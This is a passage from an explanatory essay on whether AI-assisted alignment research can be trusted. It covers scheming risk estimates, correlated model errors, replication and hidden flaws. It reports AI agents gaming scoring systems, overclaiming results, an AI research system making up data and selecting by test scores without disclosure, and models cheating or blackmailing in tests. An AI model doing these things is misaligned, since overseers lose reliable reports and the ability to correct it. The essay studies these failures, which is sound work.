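One question was how to detect a drop in a model's accuracy caused by new data that differ from the old, before anyone knows the right answers. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, none of which worked, and then argued that no such detector could exist. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, knew from experience that those signals don't work, so he accepted that result, but he called the general conclusion "a huge leap". He also recognised the agent's alternative detector as either an earlier team's method or part of another team's.

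A safety claim can go beyond its evidence in the same way. A laboratory might test a model for a hidden goal in six ways, find no sign of one, and conclude that the model has none. Each experiment could be sound, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

The other question was whether researchers can separate an AI model's "persona" into traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as formality, and measured the trait mainly by counting words associated with it, so a model that had only picked up the vocabulary would seem to have acquired the trait. David Africa of AISI, who reviewed this paper, called the measure weak and potentially circular. He also thought the agent had hand-picked its five main traits without a good reason.

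The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as Kirgis and colleagues. One reviewer pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics didn't establish the agent's general claim. But it listed serious flaws alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the work. A more lenient reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell how accurate the harsher reviewers were, since both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times.

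Neither paper is a strong example of convincing but mistaken research. The agents reported their failures honestly, and Nguyen praised how fully they documented the limitations. Both papers are closer to cases in which researchers find no solution and know they haven't found one. Agents trained on reviewers' verdicts might have hidden the weaknesses better.

Two papers is also a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the study's organisers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. However, the reviewers' objections are specific, Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews in full, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems.

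### Who would have caught the mistakes otherwise

In these experiments, people usually exposed a bad result by testing it on new data with known answers or by showing it to someone who had already worked on the question. People can't use either check for a question such as how to control a superintelligence.

None of the three studies measures how many mistakes go undetected in that situation. The researchers chose their problems partly because they could judge the answers. Their successes are therefore a good reason to use AI on faults that can be measured well, with several tests for each, but only weak evidence about tasks that are hard to supervise.

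The agents' methods were understandable, and even AI reviewers noticed the main flaws in the two papers. People might still have these advantages when no test exists. But in the April study, the shortcuts surprised the people who had designed the problem, even though they had tried hard to prevent them. With a vaguer problem and no score to investigate, they would probably have found fewer of the shortcuts.

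### What would be different with a passive tool

Only agents can fail in some of these ways. A tool that only answers questions can't probe a scoring system or resubmit its work to try for a luckier score. It also can't stop early with most of its budget unused, as both Opus 4.8 agents did in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

But people using a tool can make some of the same mistakes themselves. A researcher who tries 150 of its suggestions on one benchmark and keeps the best is also selecting for luck. If all the suggestions are equally good and random variation in the score has a standard deviation of two points, the winner will look about five points better than it is.

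The mistakes in the two rejected papers apply more directly to tool AI. In a single answer, a tool can suggest a circular measure or conclude too much from a few failed attempts. It could also recommend a training method that works only on one benchmark, and the person who ran the experiment would get the same misleading score as the agents.

The nearest thing to a trial of passive use is in the development notes for the April study. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas before any experiments, and the agents that worked from the pool made much less progress. Many of the ideas sounded principled but didn't work. The researchers didn't repeat this at full scale, but the result fits the August study, in which people also had to propose ideas without testing them. For three of the seven faults they worked on, no human idea both passed the check on general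 abilities and improved all the benchmarks.

In a tool period, researchers could run the experiments themselves and take the results back to the tool. But an agent team made about 150 attempts on one fault, and a person trying five methods a day would need 30 working days to do the same. Researchers could also do this only for questions that an experiment can settle.

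## How separate results add up to false confidence

No experiment can show directly whether a system nobody has built yet will be safe. Before ending a tool period, people would have to infer this from many smaller results, such as tests of honesty and experiments on weaker models. Bowkis and colleagues argue that their conclusion could be badly wrong even if every result was sound.

They define the overall safety assessment as an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming, given all the evidence. To justify building the system, a laboratory needs this estimate to be calibrated and to show a low risk. The assessment can be a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe), a risk report or one person's judgement. If the next system will help with alignment research, the laboratory also has to estimate whether people will be able to judge that research well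 enough to assess the system after it.

People would need this estimate only when they considered ending the tool period, because ending it would mean building agents, and agents can scheme.

### How much a test reveals

Researchers have to rely on safe substitutes for the real test, and one hard judgement is how much these reveal about the system's alignment.

Suppose a model tells no lies in 1,000 test conversations. If these are a random sample of the conversations it will have after release, people can be 95 per cent confident that it lies in fewer than about 3 in 1,000. A paper could report this without any errors. But the sample can't include a real conversation in which a lie would let the model take over a laboratory's computers. A model that lied only in that situation would get the same perfect score, and readers can't use a statistical formula to work out how likely the tested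 model is to do so.

Experiments on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, raise the same difficulty. Someone has to judge whether a planted fault resembles one that arises by accident. That judgment can be badly wrong, as it was for the lie detector that worked on deliberately flawed code but failed on ordinary mistakes.

People also have to judge whether the research covers enough of the relevant questions. A laboratory might have a hundred good papers on whether its models are honest and none on whether they would resist being switched off.

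### Ten papers with one assumption

The other hard judgement is how to combine results that could all be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that rely on the same theory of AI behaviour, each providing evidence that the next system is not scheming. Their example of such a theory is the persona selection model, roughly the idea that an AI assistant acts out a human-like character it learned from its training text. They don't give numbers, so the figures here are illustrative.

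Start with a 50 per cent chance that the next system is scheming, or odds of 1 to 1. Each paper reports a result that is three times as likely if the system is not scheming. If the papers are independent, people can multiply:

odds that the system is not scheming = 1 × 3^10 = 59,049 to 1

This leaves about 1 chance in 59,000 that it is scheming.

Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is false, in which case all ten papers would have been reassuring whatever the system was like. To keep the calculation simple, assume that a system that isn't scheming always produces a reassuring result. If the theory is true, a scheming system produces one a third of the time. Then:

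P(ten reassuring papers | not scheming) = 1

P(ten reassuring papers | scheming) = 0.9 × (1/3)^10 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.100015

The odds that the system is not scheming are now only about 10 to 1, which leaves about 1 chance in 11 that it is. More papers of the same kind would shrink the term (1/3)^10, which is already tiny, but would not change the 0.1.

| Reassuring papers | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming if all rely on the doubtful theory |
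|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 3.5 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 6 |
| 5 | 1 in 244 | 1 in 10.6 |
| 10 | 1 in 59,050 | 1 in 11 |
| 20 | 1 in 3.5 billion | 1 in 11 |

Ten reassuring papers should raise the chance that the theory is false from 10 to 18 per cent. Reassuring results are certain if the theory is false, but if it is true, they are likely only when the system is not scheming.

Other kinds of evidence would help much more. One extra paper of the same strength that didn't rely on the theory would reduce the risk to 1 in 31. Testing the theory until there was only a 1 per cent chance it was false would reduce the risk to about 1 in 101. If five of the ten papers had relied on a different theory, equally doubtful but unrelated, the risk would have been about 1 in 94 without any extra work.

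People who know that AI research is unreliable may trust all of it less. This would prevent some false confidence but also waste some good research, and it doesn't solve the problem when papers take little effort to produce. Suppose people count each paper as favouring "not scheming" by 1.5 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, but still treat the papers as independent. Ten papers leave an estimated risk of 1 in 59, which is fairly cautious. Another ten bring it down to 1 in 3,326, although the chance that the theory is false hasn't changed.

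Papers can share more than a theory. The same model may have helped write them, so that they all inherit flaws in its training, and the same reviewers may have approved them. Some connections are obvious, as when two papers use the same technique, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that others may not show up in any pair of papers. For example, if you toss two coins and record whether they match as a third result, any two of the three results look unrelated, but together they determine the third.

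Separate results can also become connected suddenly. If a new system learned to manipulate its own training, the results of every paper that had assumed this was impossible would fail at once. Similarly, many investors caught out in 2008 had estimated how often mortgages would default together using data from years when house prices kept rising, and then prices fell across the country.

### How often models make the same mistakes

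Human researchers in separate groups tend to make different mistakes and correct each other's. A commenter on *Alignment is not solved*, a post Leike wrote in January 2026, worried that this correction would stop working if most research came from one model or a few closely related ones. A laboratory could use tools from several companies for more independent opinions, but research on how often models share errors suggests that this would help less than people might hope.

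The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. On one collection of about 14,000 questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another collection, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did accurate models from different companies.

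Random choice is a low baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract independent people too. But when one model checks another's work, it doesn't matter why both give the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

Accurate models also agree often simply because they are usually right, so a fair measure has to allow for this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built theirs on an existing formula:

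similarity = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

Overlap is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time have an expected overlap of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent. If their observed overlap is 91 per cent, their similarity is 0.5, because 91 is halfway between 82 and 100. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models favour and how strongly. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If this continues, AI reviewers will become less independent as people rely on them more.

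Another way to describe the problem is to ask how many independent judges a panel is really worth. If *n* judges make errors with an average correlation of *r*, then:

effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used nine models from seven families to judge questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between the models was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never all be wrong together.

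Kohli's figures for human judges are better, between 4.0 and 5.8, but the comparison is not quite fair. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so a mistake that most of them shared would have counted as correct.

Those models are now old, but more recent ones don't seem to be more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time on a general benchmark, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

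Adding weaker models can make a panel more diverse without making it more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for GPT, Claude and Grok. On a safety benchmark that was much harder for the leading models, the mixed panel did slightly better than those three, at 71.3 per cent compared with 68. A majority can also outvote a model that has the correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority was right on 84.3 per cent, and the best single model on 90.5 per cent.

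Of these tasks, estimating an unknown number is the closest to a safety assessment. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to be wrong about the same quantities in the same direction. Asking one model repeatedly averages out its random variation but not its bias. In one comparison, pooling 15 different models didn't reduce the bias either, though it would have shrunk almost fourfold if the models' errors had been independent.

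Some of the apparent errors are flaws in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes 160 questions that all 37 models got wrong, and in some cases the models agreed on an answer because the test was flawed. Such flaws could exaggerate the correlations, but removing suspect questions made little difference in the estimation study.

All of these models answered questions on request, as tool AI would. But the questions had known answers, and none of the studies measured errors in alignment research. Two tools might agree less often when writing a long argument than when choosing among four options, or they might agree more often, because alignment is a small field and they would have learned it from many of the same papers.

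Human researchers can also think alike. *Reflections on AISI*, an essay by someone who went to work at the institute, partly attributes the narrow range of safety strategies that AI companies pursue to groupthink. If the companies' tools and staff favour the same few strategies, even a careful human review may not be a very independent check.

### From the assessment to the decision

Suppose a laboratory has promised to withhold agents until the chance that the next system is scheming falls below 1 per cent. Its estimate of that chance is almost 600 times below the limit if it treats the ten papers as independent, but nine times the limit if it allows for the theory they share. So two people could agree about the contents of every paper and still disagree about whether to end the tool period.

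The 10 per cent chance that the theory is false is also a matter of judgement. If sensible people put it between 1 and 20 per cent, the remaining risk ranges from about 1 in 101 to about 1 in 6. A laboratory that wants to go ahead can choose 1 per cent and narrowly meet its own limit without changing or hiding any results.

An AI tool can write another assessment in minutes, which would make it easier to find a reassuring answer. Suppose each draft has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system, and the drafts are independent. If the laboratory asks for 20 drafts, adjusting its instructions each time, it has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one that clears the system. The staff may sincerely believe that each adjustment fixed a flaw in the previous draft. They could guard against this error by choosing the method and the limit before they see any results, and by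 counting every draft.

There will probably be pressure to do otherwise. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that the evidence will be ambiguous and people will have to choose between gambling on a superhuman system and blocking its release. Blocking it would definitely lose revenue and time, while the danger would be only a disputed estimate. Leaders who merely want a project to look safe, as in one of Wentworth's stories, would have plenty of respectable ways to get the estimate they wanted.

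Complacency could have the same effect without any pressure. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that handing research over to AI may seem fine at first, and that early successes could leave little margin if the work later goes wrong. It suggests that governments may need to set a limit near the point of handover. In a tool period, people would still run the research, but they could gradually let the tool decide what the results show when taken together.

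### Whether people can learn from failure

An overconfident assessment would be much less dangerous if people could discover the mistake and try again. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin of AISI explains that this may be hard because the most direct feedback is often the least safe. A petri dish experiment can't hurt a patient, but it may not show what a drug will do to one. Giving a patient the drug does show this, but if the drug is fatal, the result comes too late to save the patient.

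Developers who want an AI system to make money have many options between these extremes. They can let it manage a pretend investment account, then a real one, and eventually a company. Each step gives them more direct feedback at a greater risk, but they could survive a failure at any stage. The most direct test of alignment would use a real superintelligence, and they might not survive a failure there. Safer substitutes, such as asking people whether the research looks good, may not measure what matters. Griffin worries that alignment research could therefore fall behind research on making AI more capable, even if the alignment problem is solvable.

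*All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* extends this to every technical plan, whether it relies on theory or experiment, and argues that people must find a way to take much smaller steps.

Leike thinks the steps are already fairly small. In *Alignment is not solved* he describes how several models from early 2025 lied or cheated on programming tests as companies used more reinforcement learning. This made him nervous enough to write an internal memo, which he says didn't age well. In automated audits, Anthropic's models improved considerably between May and November 2025. Some simple changes to the training data also nearly eliminated one kind of serious misbehaviour, which had included blackmail in test scenarios.

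He expects AIs that can do research to emerge from a series of modest improvements to existing models, so people can adjust their safeguards along the way. His goal is still a trustworthy AI researcher rather than an aligned superintelligence, and he expects people to understand its work because it is in their own field.

Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who says people can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, because no single new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic similarly values model organisms because they let researchers practise. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) adds that models have so far shown little sign of significant scheming or collusion, so people can use them to monitor one another. But even without colluding, the models may miss the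 same things.

The improvement Leike describes is evidence that people can find faults and correct them. But much of that evidence comes from AI auditors and AI judges, which could have blind spots of their own. Anthropic checked for one possible blind spot, that models behave better because they recognise a test. When the company removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests, the model became less aware of them and behaved better. Yet Greenblatt found the same model overselling unfinished work, so it evidently could do well in an audit and still behave in a way that produces convincing errors.

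Leike also says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what today's models produce. Hubinger and Greenblatt agree that this will change with systems much more capable than people. So the two sides accept many of the same facts, and disagree mainly about how useful experience with weaker systems will be then.

Trial and error works only if dangerous faults first appear, in some recognisable form, in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe. Each new system must also be similar enough to the last that most of what people have learned still applies, and developers must stop when they see a problem. Griffin's worry is justified if at least one fatal fault gives no early warning, or gives one that people misinterpret. Finding many other faults early doesn't rule this out, because a fault that gives no early warning wouldn't be among them.

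A tool period could make some of this harder, because Leike's small steps are between models that people already use as agents. If people hold agents back for years while tools keep improving, they will learn a lot about tools but little about how agents fail. The first agent built from the newest tool could then be a very large step. People could make that step smaller by starting with agents built from much older and weaker models, and waiting to see how those fail before moving on.

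### Mapping what the results share

Bowkis and colleagues suggest using Bayesian belief networks, a technique from safety engineering. A network is a diagram with a point for every claim, assumption and result, and arrows to each result from the factors that affect it. People estimate how likely each result is under every combination of those factors, and a computer combines the estimates.

The ten-papers example is a small network of this kind. Two arrows lead to each paper, one from whether the system is scheming and one from whether the theory is true. The probability that a paper is reassuring is therefore:

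| | Theory true | Theory false |
|---|---|---|
| System not scheming | 1 | 1 |
| System scheming | 1/3 | 1 |

With a map like this, a laboratory could see that all ten papers depend on one theory and test that theory instead of commissioning an eleventh paper.

Real maps would be much harder to draw, because ten true-or-false assumptions have 1,024 possible combinations and most of the probabilities would be guesses. A simple summary, such as the average correlation between judges, can also mislead. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a small group of judges, this average could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find which mistakes the judges share. For alignment, the examples could be old research questions that later experiments have settled.

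A map can include only the connections people know about. If the tool that helped write the papers also draws the map, it may omit an assumption that it also failed to identify in the papers. A laboratory could add an entry for "something we have all missed". But if it gave this entry a 5 per cent chance of making all the evidence worthless, the risk in the example could never fall below 1 in 21, however many papers the laboratory had and however well it tested the theory. The laboratory could then never meet a 1 per cent limit, so it would be tempted to leave the entry out.

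### Condensing the research

The calculation is easier when the assessment depends on fewer results. In the best case, a single experiment would settle the question. A laboratory could also have an AI system pick the most important papers, but people would then have to trust its choice.

Bowkis and colleagues propose a method called compactification. An AI system periodically produces a few new pieces of research that capture the findings of a large collection of papers. A separate AI system reads only these new pieces and tries to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The new pieces score higher when its predictions are more accurate, and developers can train the first system to raise that score. Bowkis and colleagues suggest this as a research project and have not yet shown that it works.

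A high score would show that the condensed papers agree with the originals, not that they are right. If a hundred papers rely on a false theory, four papers that summarise them perfectly will rely on it too. The system that makes the predictions may also fill in gaps from its own training, so the condensed papers seem more complete than they are. But ten full-time reviewers could spend 100 hours on each of the four papers in a week, which should be long enough to examine the assumptions all four share.

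## Replication and access to the full research record

Careful readers can find a bad assumption in a paper. But they have to repeat the work or look at the records behind it to find a bug in code they haven't seen, or to learn that nine experiments failed before the one the paper describes.

### Four ways to check a result

People use the word "replication" for several different checks, which catch different errors:

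| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the same code on the same data | Invented or miscopied numbers, missing files | Bugs in the code, flaws in the data or design |
| Rebuilding the experiment from its description | Bugs in the original code, steps the paper leaves out | Flaws in the design itself, results peculiar to one dataset |
| Testing the claim on new models and data | Lucky results, methods that work in only one setting | A measure that misleads in the new setting too |
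| Testing whether the measure means what people say it means | Scores that rise for the wrong reason | Other explanations that nobody has thought of |

Suppose the lie detector that responds to awkward phrasing scores 92 per cent. One team reruns the code and also gets 92, a second writes its own version from the paper and gets 91, and a third tries the method on a different model and a different collection of statements and gets 89. If the false statements in both collections are awkwardly phrased, these results would convince most people that the detector works, but would confirm only that it can pick up awkward phrasing. To find out what it measures, someone has to test it on false statements that are fluent and true statements that are awkwardly phrased.

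In the April 2026 experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, picking the most common answer to each mathematics problem should also work if someone reran or rebuilt the experiment. It even worked on new test questions, although it gave no evidence about learning from a weak teacher. Testing on new models does catch other problems, such as when the agents' method made no clear difference to a production model.

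Purely conceptual claims, such as how a superintelligence would behave, leave nothing to repeat, so people can only look for flaws in the reasoning.

### What a replication adds

In the earlier example with 1,000 results, reviewers accepted 270, of which 90 were correct and 180 mistaken. Suppose someone tries to replicate all 270 and succeeds with 90 per cent of the correct results and 20 per cent of the mistaken ones. That leaves 81 correct results and 36 mistaken ones, so the correct share rises from 33 to 69 per cent.

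The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

odds that a result is correct, after it passes = odds before × (share of correct results that pass / share of mistaken results that pass)

Here the odds that the result is correct start at 1 to 2, and a successful replication multiplies them by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. If the replicator shares the original's errors and passes 80 per cent of mistaken results, the factor is only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125.

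| Replication | Correct results left | Mistaken results left | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| One, independent | 81 | 36 | 69% |
| Two, both independent | 73 | 7 | 91% |
| One that shares the original's errors | 81 | 144 | 36% |

A replication could easily repeat the original study's errors. If a paper leaves out a step and someone asks the AI tool that helped write it to rebuild the experiment, the tool may fill the gap with the same mistake. Using another company's tool may help less than people hope, because different models often make the same mistakes.

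Some evidence from social science is more encouraging. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) covers twenty runs of two coding agents on whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. One agent's methods were as varied as the human teams', and the other's were considerably more varied. The agents reached broadly similar conclusions to the human teams. Varied methods make it less likely that one odd choice of analysis decides the result, but a flaw in the shared data could still mislead every run.

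### How well people replicate published work

The best-known measurement of how often human research replicates comes from psychology. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, reported repeating 100 studies from three leading journals with new data. Statistically significant results appeared in 97 per cent of the original studies but only 36 per cent of the repeats, and the effects in the repeats were about half as large on average. Some of the findings that failed to replicate may still be right, since a repeat can fail by chance or because the participants differ. Even so, peer-reviewed human research clearly falls well short of perfection, so AI research would not have to be nearly perfect to match it.

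*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study in which Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine learning papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 162, or 64 per cent. It adds that other studies attribute such failures to missing code, missing data and vague descriptions. A failed replication may therefore show only that the paper was poorly documented.

### How well AI systems do it

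In April 2025, OpenAI made an early measurement of how well AI agents replicate research. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) had agents rebuild 20 papers from ICML, a major machine-learning conference, and divided the work into 8,316 parts that could be graded separately. People with PhD-level training in machine learning did better than the agents on some of the same papers.

Rerunning code was much easier. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied CORE-Bench, where agents get a paper's code and data and have to make the code run. CORE-Bench uses only papers whose code people have confirmed to work. Salunkhe and colleagues instead took 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, along with whatever their authors had released, and chose one result from each for agents to reproduce.

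| Source | Date | Task | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starace and colleagues | April 2025 | Rebuild the paper from scratch | 21% |
| Nadgir and colleagues | June 2026 | Rerun code known to work | 100% |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | September 2026 | Reproduce a result with code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | September 2026 | The same, but train the model first | 27% |
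| Salunkhe and colleagues | September 2026 | The same, but write the code first | 15% |

The 2025 score of 21 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 2026 score of 15 per cent, because the first gives credit for partly finished work, while the second counts only papers whose main result the agent reproduced. Salunkhe and colleagues also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the strongest models would probably do better. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that no agent tested on the PRBench benchmark had reproduced a physics paper from start to finish. But such findings date quickly. The survey also reports that the best score on a set of machine-learning competitions rose from 17 per cent in October 2024 to 64 per cent in February 2026.

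When Nadgir and colleagues read the logs of agents tested on CORE-Bench, they found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. In some tasks, an agent could read the answer from a file that the authors had left behind, without running anything. The best agents still scored close to 100 per cent after the researchers fixed these tasks, so the ability was real, but the original scores couldn't have shown that.

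Agents' own verdicts are a poor guide to whether they succeeded. Salunkhe and colleagues found that agents claimed 128 successes in 400 attempts. A separate AI grader traced each number back to the run that produced it and confirmed only 73. The most common mistake, made in 63 attempts, was to write a new version of the method without checking any part of it against the paper's figures. Agents can also underestimate their success. Nadgir and colleagues found that five agents succeeded 93 per cent of the time but reported an average confidence of 32 per cent, and their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

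These benchmarks mostly measure how often agents can reproduce results that are presumably correct (the 90 per cent in the example). None measures how often a replication wrongly passes a mistaken result (the 20 per cent). Agents come close to 90 per cent when they rerun working code, but a rerun also passes nearly every mistaken result whose fault lies in the design. Rebuilding catches more faults, but agents often fail at it even when the paper is right. If replication passed 41 per cent of correct results and 20 per cent of mistaken ones, filtering the 270 results this way would raise the correct share to only 51 per cent and discard more than half of the correct ones.

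A larger trial in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), did look for false claims. Volunteers had 19 days to try to reproduce papers with coding agents and publish their logs. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that an automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51 per cent of the 2,226 papers the volunteers examined. The judge counted 266 papers as fully reproduced and found a false or disputed claim in 23 per cent. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, so a single replication can evidently be wrong, whether it succeeds or fails.

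In a tool period, people would run the replications and a tool would help them write the code. They would get through fewer papers than agents could, but they would also be less likely to stop early. In the study by Salunkhe and colleagues, the agents stopped early, using on average only 29 per cent of their computing budget in failed attempts.

### What the paper leaves out

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for hidden flaws in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out a research project and write the paper. They invented a task so that neither system could have seen the answers in its training data. The systems had to develop a method for working out which strings of coloured shapes satisfied a hidden rule.

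Luo and colleagues tested whether the systems would cheat by training on the test data. They made some of the test answers wrong at random. If 20 per cent are wrong, a method that hasn't trained on them should score no more than about 80 per cent. They found no sign of such cheating, but The AI Scientist v2 reported a perfect score in three of 20 runs. It had sometimes made up its own data or used only part of the data it was given, and its papers didn't always mention this.

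Both systems also tended to pick results because they had high test scores. The researchers gave each system five versions of a project and swapped the test scores, so that the version with the worst training results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that version before the swap but chose it 49 per cent of the time afterwards. Someone who reads only the final paper can't know that four other versions existed.

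Luo and colleagues then had an AI model look for four kinds of flaw, first using only the paper and then using the paper, logs and code. Half of the projects had the flaw it was looking for.

| What the AI reviewer saw | Flawed projects caught | Sound projects wrongly flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 47.0% | 44.3% | 51.4% |
| Paper, logs and code | 78.3% | 30.0% | 74.0% |

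With the paper alone, the reviewer did about as well as chance. Reading the logs and code as well cut its false acceptance rate from 53 to about 22 per cent. If it performed the same way on the 270 accepted results, the correct share would rise from 33 to 34 per cent with the papers alone, and to 62 per cent with the logs and code included.

The reviewer was a 2025 model, now out of date, and the study doesn't show how well people would have done. The reviewer also had instructions describing each flaw, so it would probably have been worse at catching problems it wasn't told to look for. But the advantage of seeing the logs shouldn't depend much on who reads them, because some of the evidence is missing from the paper.

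Agents record their failed attempts automatically, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues point out, whereas human researchers usually publish only what worked. Laboratories could lose this advantage during a period of tool AI. The tool's side of the record is easy to save, but a person may run an experiment six times and report only one of the runs. A laboratory would need to save every run automatically, along with every request to the tool and every answer the researchers threw away.

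### Fixing the plan and hiding the test

Researchers can register an analysis in advance by writing down what they will test, how they will measure it and what would count as failure. Readers can then check whether the paper follows the plan. Salunkhe and colleagues did something similar when they chose which result to reproduce and set the standard for success before any agent started.

Access to the full research record matters more when a tool can suggest another analysis in seconds. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) found that two agents could reproduce a large share of published findings from the original data and code. But subtle changes in a request's wording could push the agents to search for an analysis that confirmed a hypothesis. A passive tool could react to wording in the same way, so researchers should register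 the exact request as well as the analysis.

A registered plan stops people from switching later to a measure that makes their results look better, but it doesn't help if the original measure was bad.

Held-out tests use data that the tool has never seen. Scores can reveal the answers even when the answers are hidden, as they did in the April study. A person who pastes each score into the next request to a tool reveals the same kind of information, but more slowly. A laboratory could have a separate team keep the test, use it once for each claim and report only whether the claim passed.

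The tool's training data may also have included the test. Salunkhe and colleagues warn that their agents could have learned from the authors' published code. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects that people finished after the model's training cutoff, so that the outcomes are known but aren't in the training data.

### Planting known errors

A laboratory can estimate the false acceptance rate by planting errors itself. Suppose it hides 50 mistaken results among the genuine ones and reviewers accept 10 of them. The estimated rate is 20 per cent, but with so few planted errors the true rate could easily be anywhere from 11 to 33 per cent. In the example with 1,000 results, this means that between 23 and 47 per cent of the results reviewers accept would be correct. Planting 200 errors would narrow the range for the false acceptance rate to about 15 to 26 per cent.

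The estimate is also reliable only if the planted errors resemble real ones. In the earlier example, reviewers accepted 42 per cent of mistaken proposals, but only 10 per cent of those with familiar flaws. A laboratory that planted only familiar flaws would measure a 10 per cent acceptance rate and wrongly conclude that its reviewers were very good.

Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. An AI may introduce errors that people wouldn't think of, which makes the test more realistic. The first team must keep a complete list of the planted errors, or some could end up in later research. The study by Luo and colleagues is a small measurement of this sort, because they planted some of the flaws, including nearly all the kinds that the two systems rarely produced by themselves.

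### Which results to replicate

Replication by AI is already fairly cheap. Salunkhe and colleagues spent an average of $12.21 on each attempt and $66 for each confirmed success, so one attempt at each of the 270 accepted results would cost about $3,300. Interpreting the failures is harder. Even at their best success rate of 41 per cent, about 159 attempts would fail, and someone would have to work out whether the result or the agent was at fault.

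AI can also speed up the people who check research. In a small randomised experiment by Nadgir and colleagues, people working with an agent reproduced papers in less than half the time that unaided people took. A fifth of the unaided attempts hit the three-hour limit, so the true time saving was probably larger. But if research output grows tenfold, reviewers who work twice as fast will still fall behind.

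They will therefore have to choose, and the likeliest mistakes are not always the best place to start. A rough measure of what a replication is worth is:

value = chance the result is wrong × chance the replication would reveal it × number of later results that depend on it

If a replication reveals 80 per cent of errors, a result that is 60 per cent likely to be wrong and has two later results depending on it scores 0.96 (0.8 × 0.6 × 2). A result that is 10 per cent likely to be wrong but supports 60 later results scores 4.8 (0.8 × 0.1 × 60), so it should be replicated first. By this rule, a benchmark that dozens of projects use, or a theory that ten safety papers share, would usually rank near the top.

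People won't always know which results other work depends on, so they should also replicate some results at random. If they picked 30 of the 270 accepted results and could reliably tell which were wrong, they would expect to find that about 20 were. That would be enough to show that the whole collection was unreliable, even if they had never suspected any of those 20.

Agents are already good at rerunning code, and in a laboratory that won't use agents, a person can do it with a tool's help. Experienced researchers should probably spend most of their time testing what a measure means, because that requires someone to think of another reason for a high score.

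## Formal proofs and machine-checked results

Replication makes a mistaken result less likely to survive but can't rule the mistake out. Mathematics allows a stronger check, because a computer can verify every step of an argument once someone has written it in a proof assistant, a program with a language precise enough for a machine to follow. Most of the recent AI results use a proof assistant called Lean.

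### How Lean checks a proof

This is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
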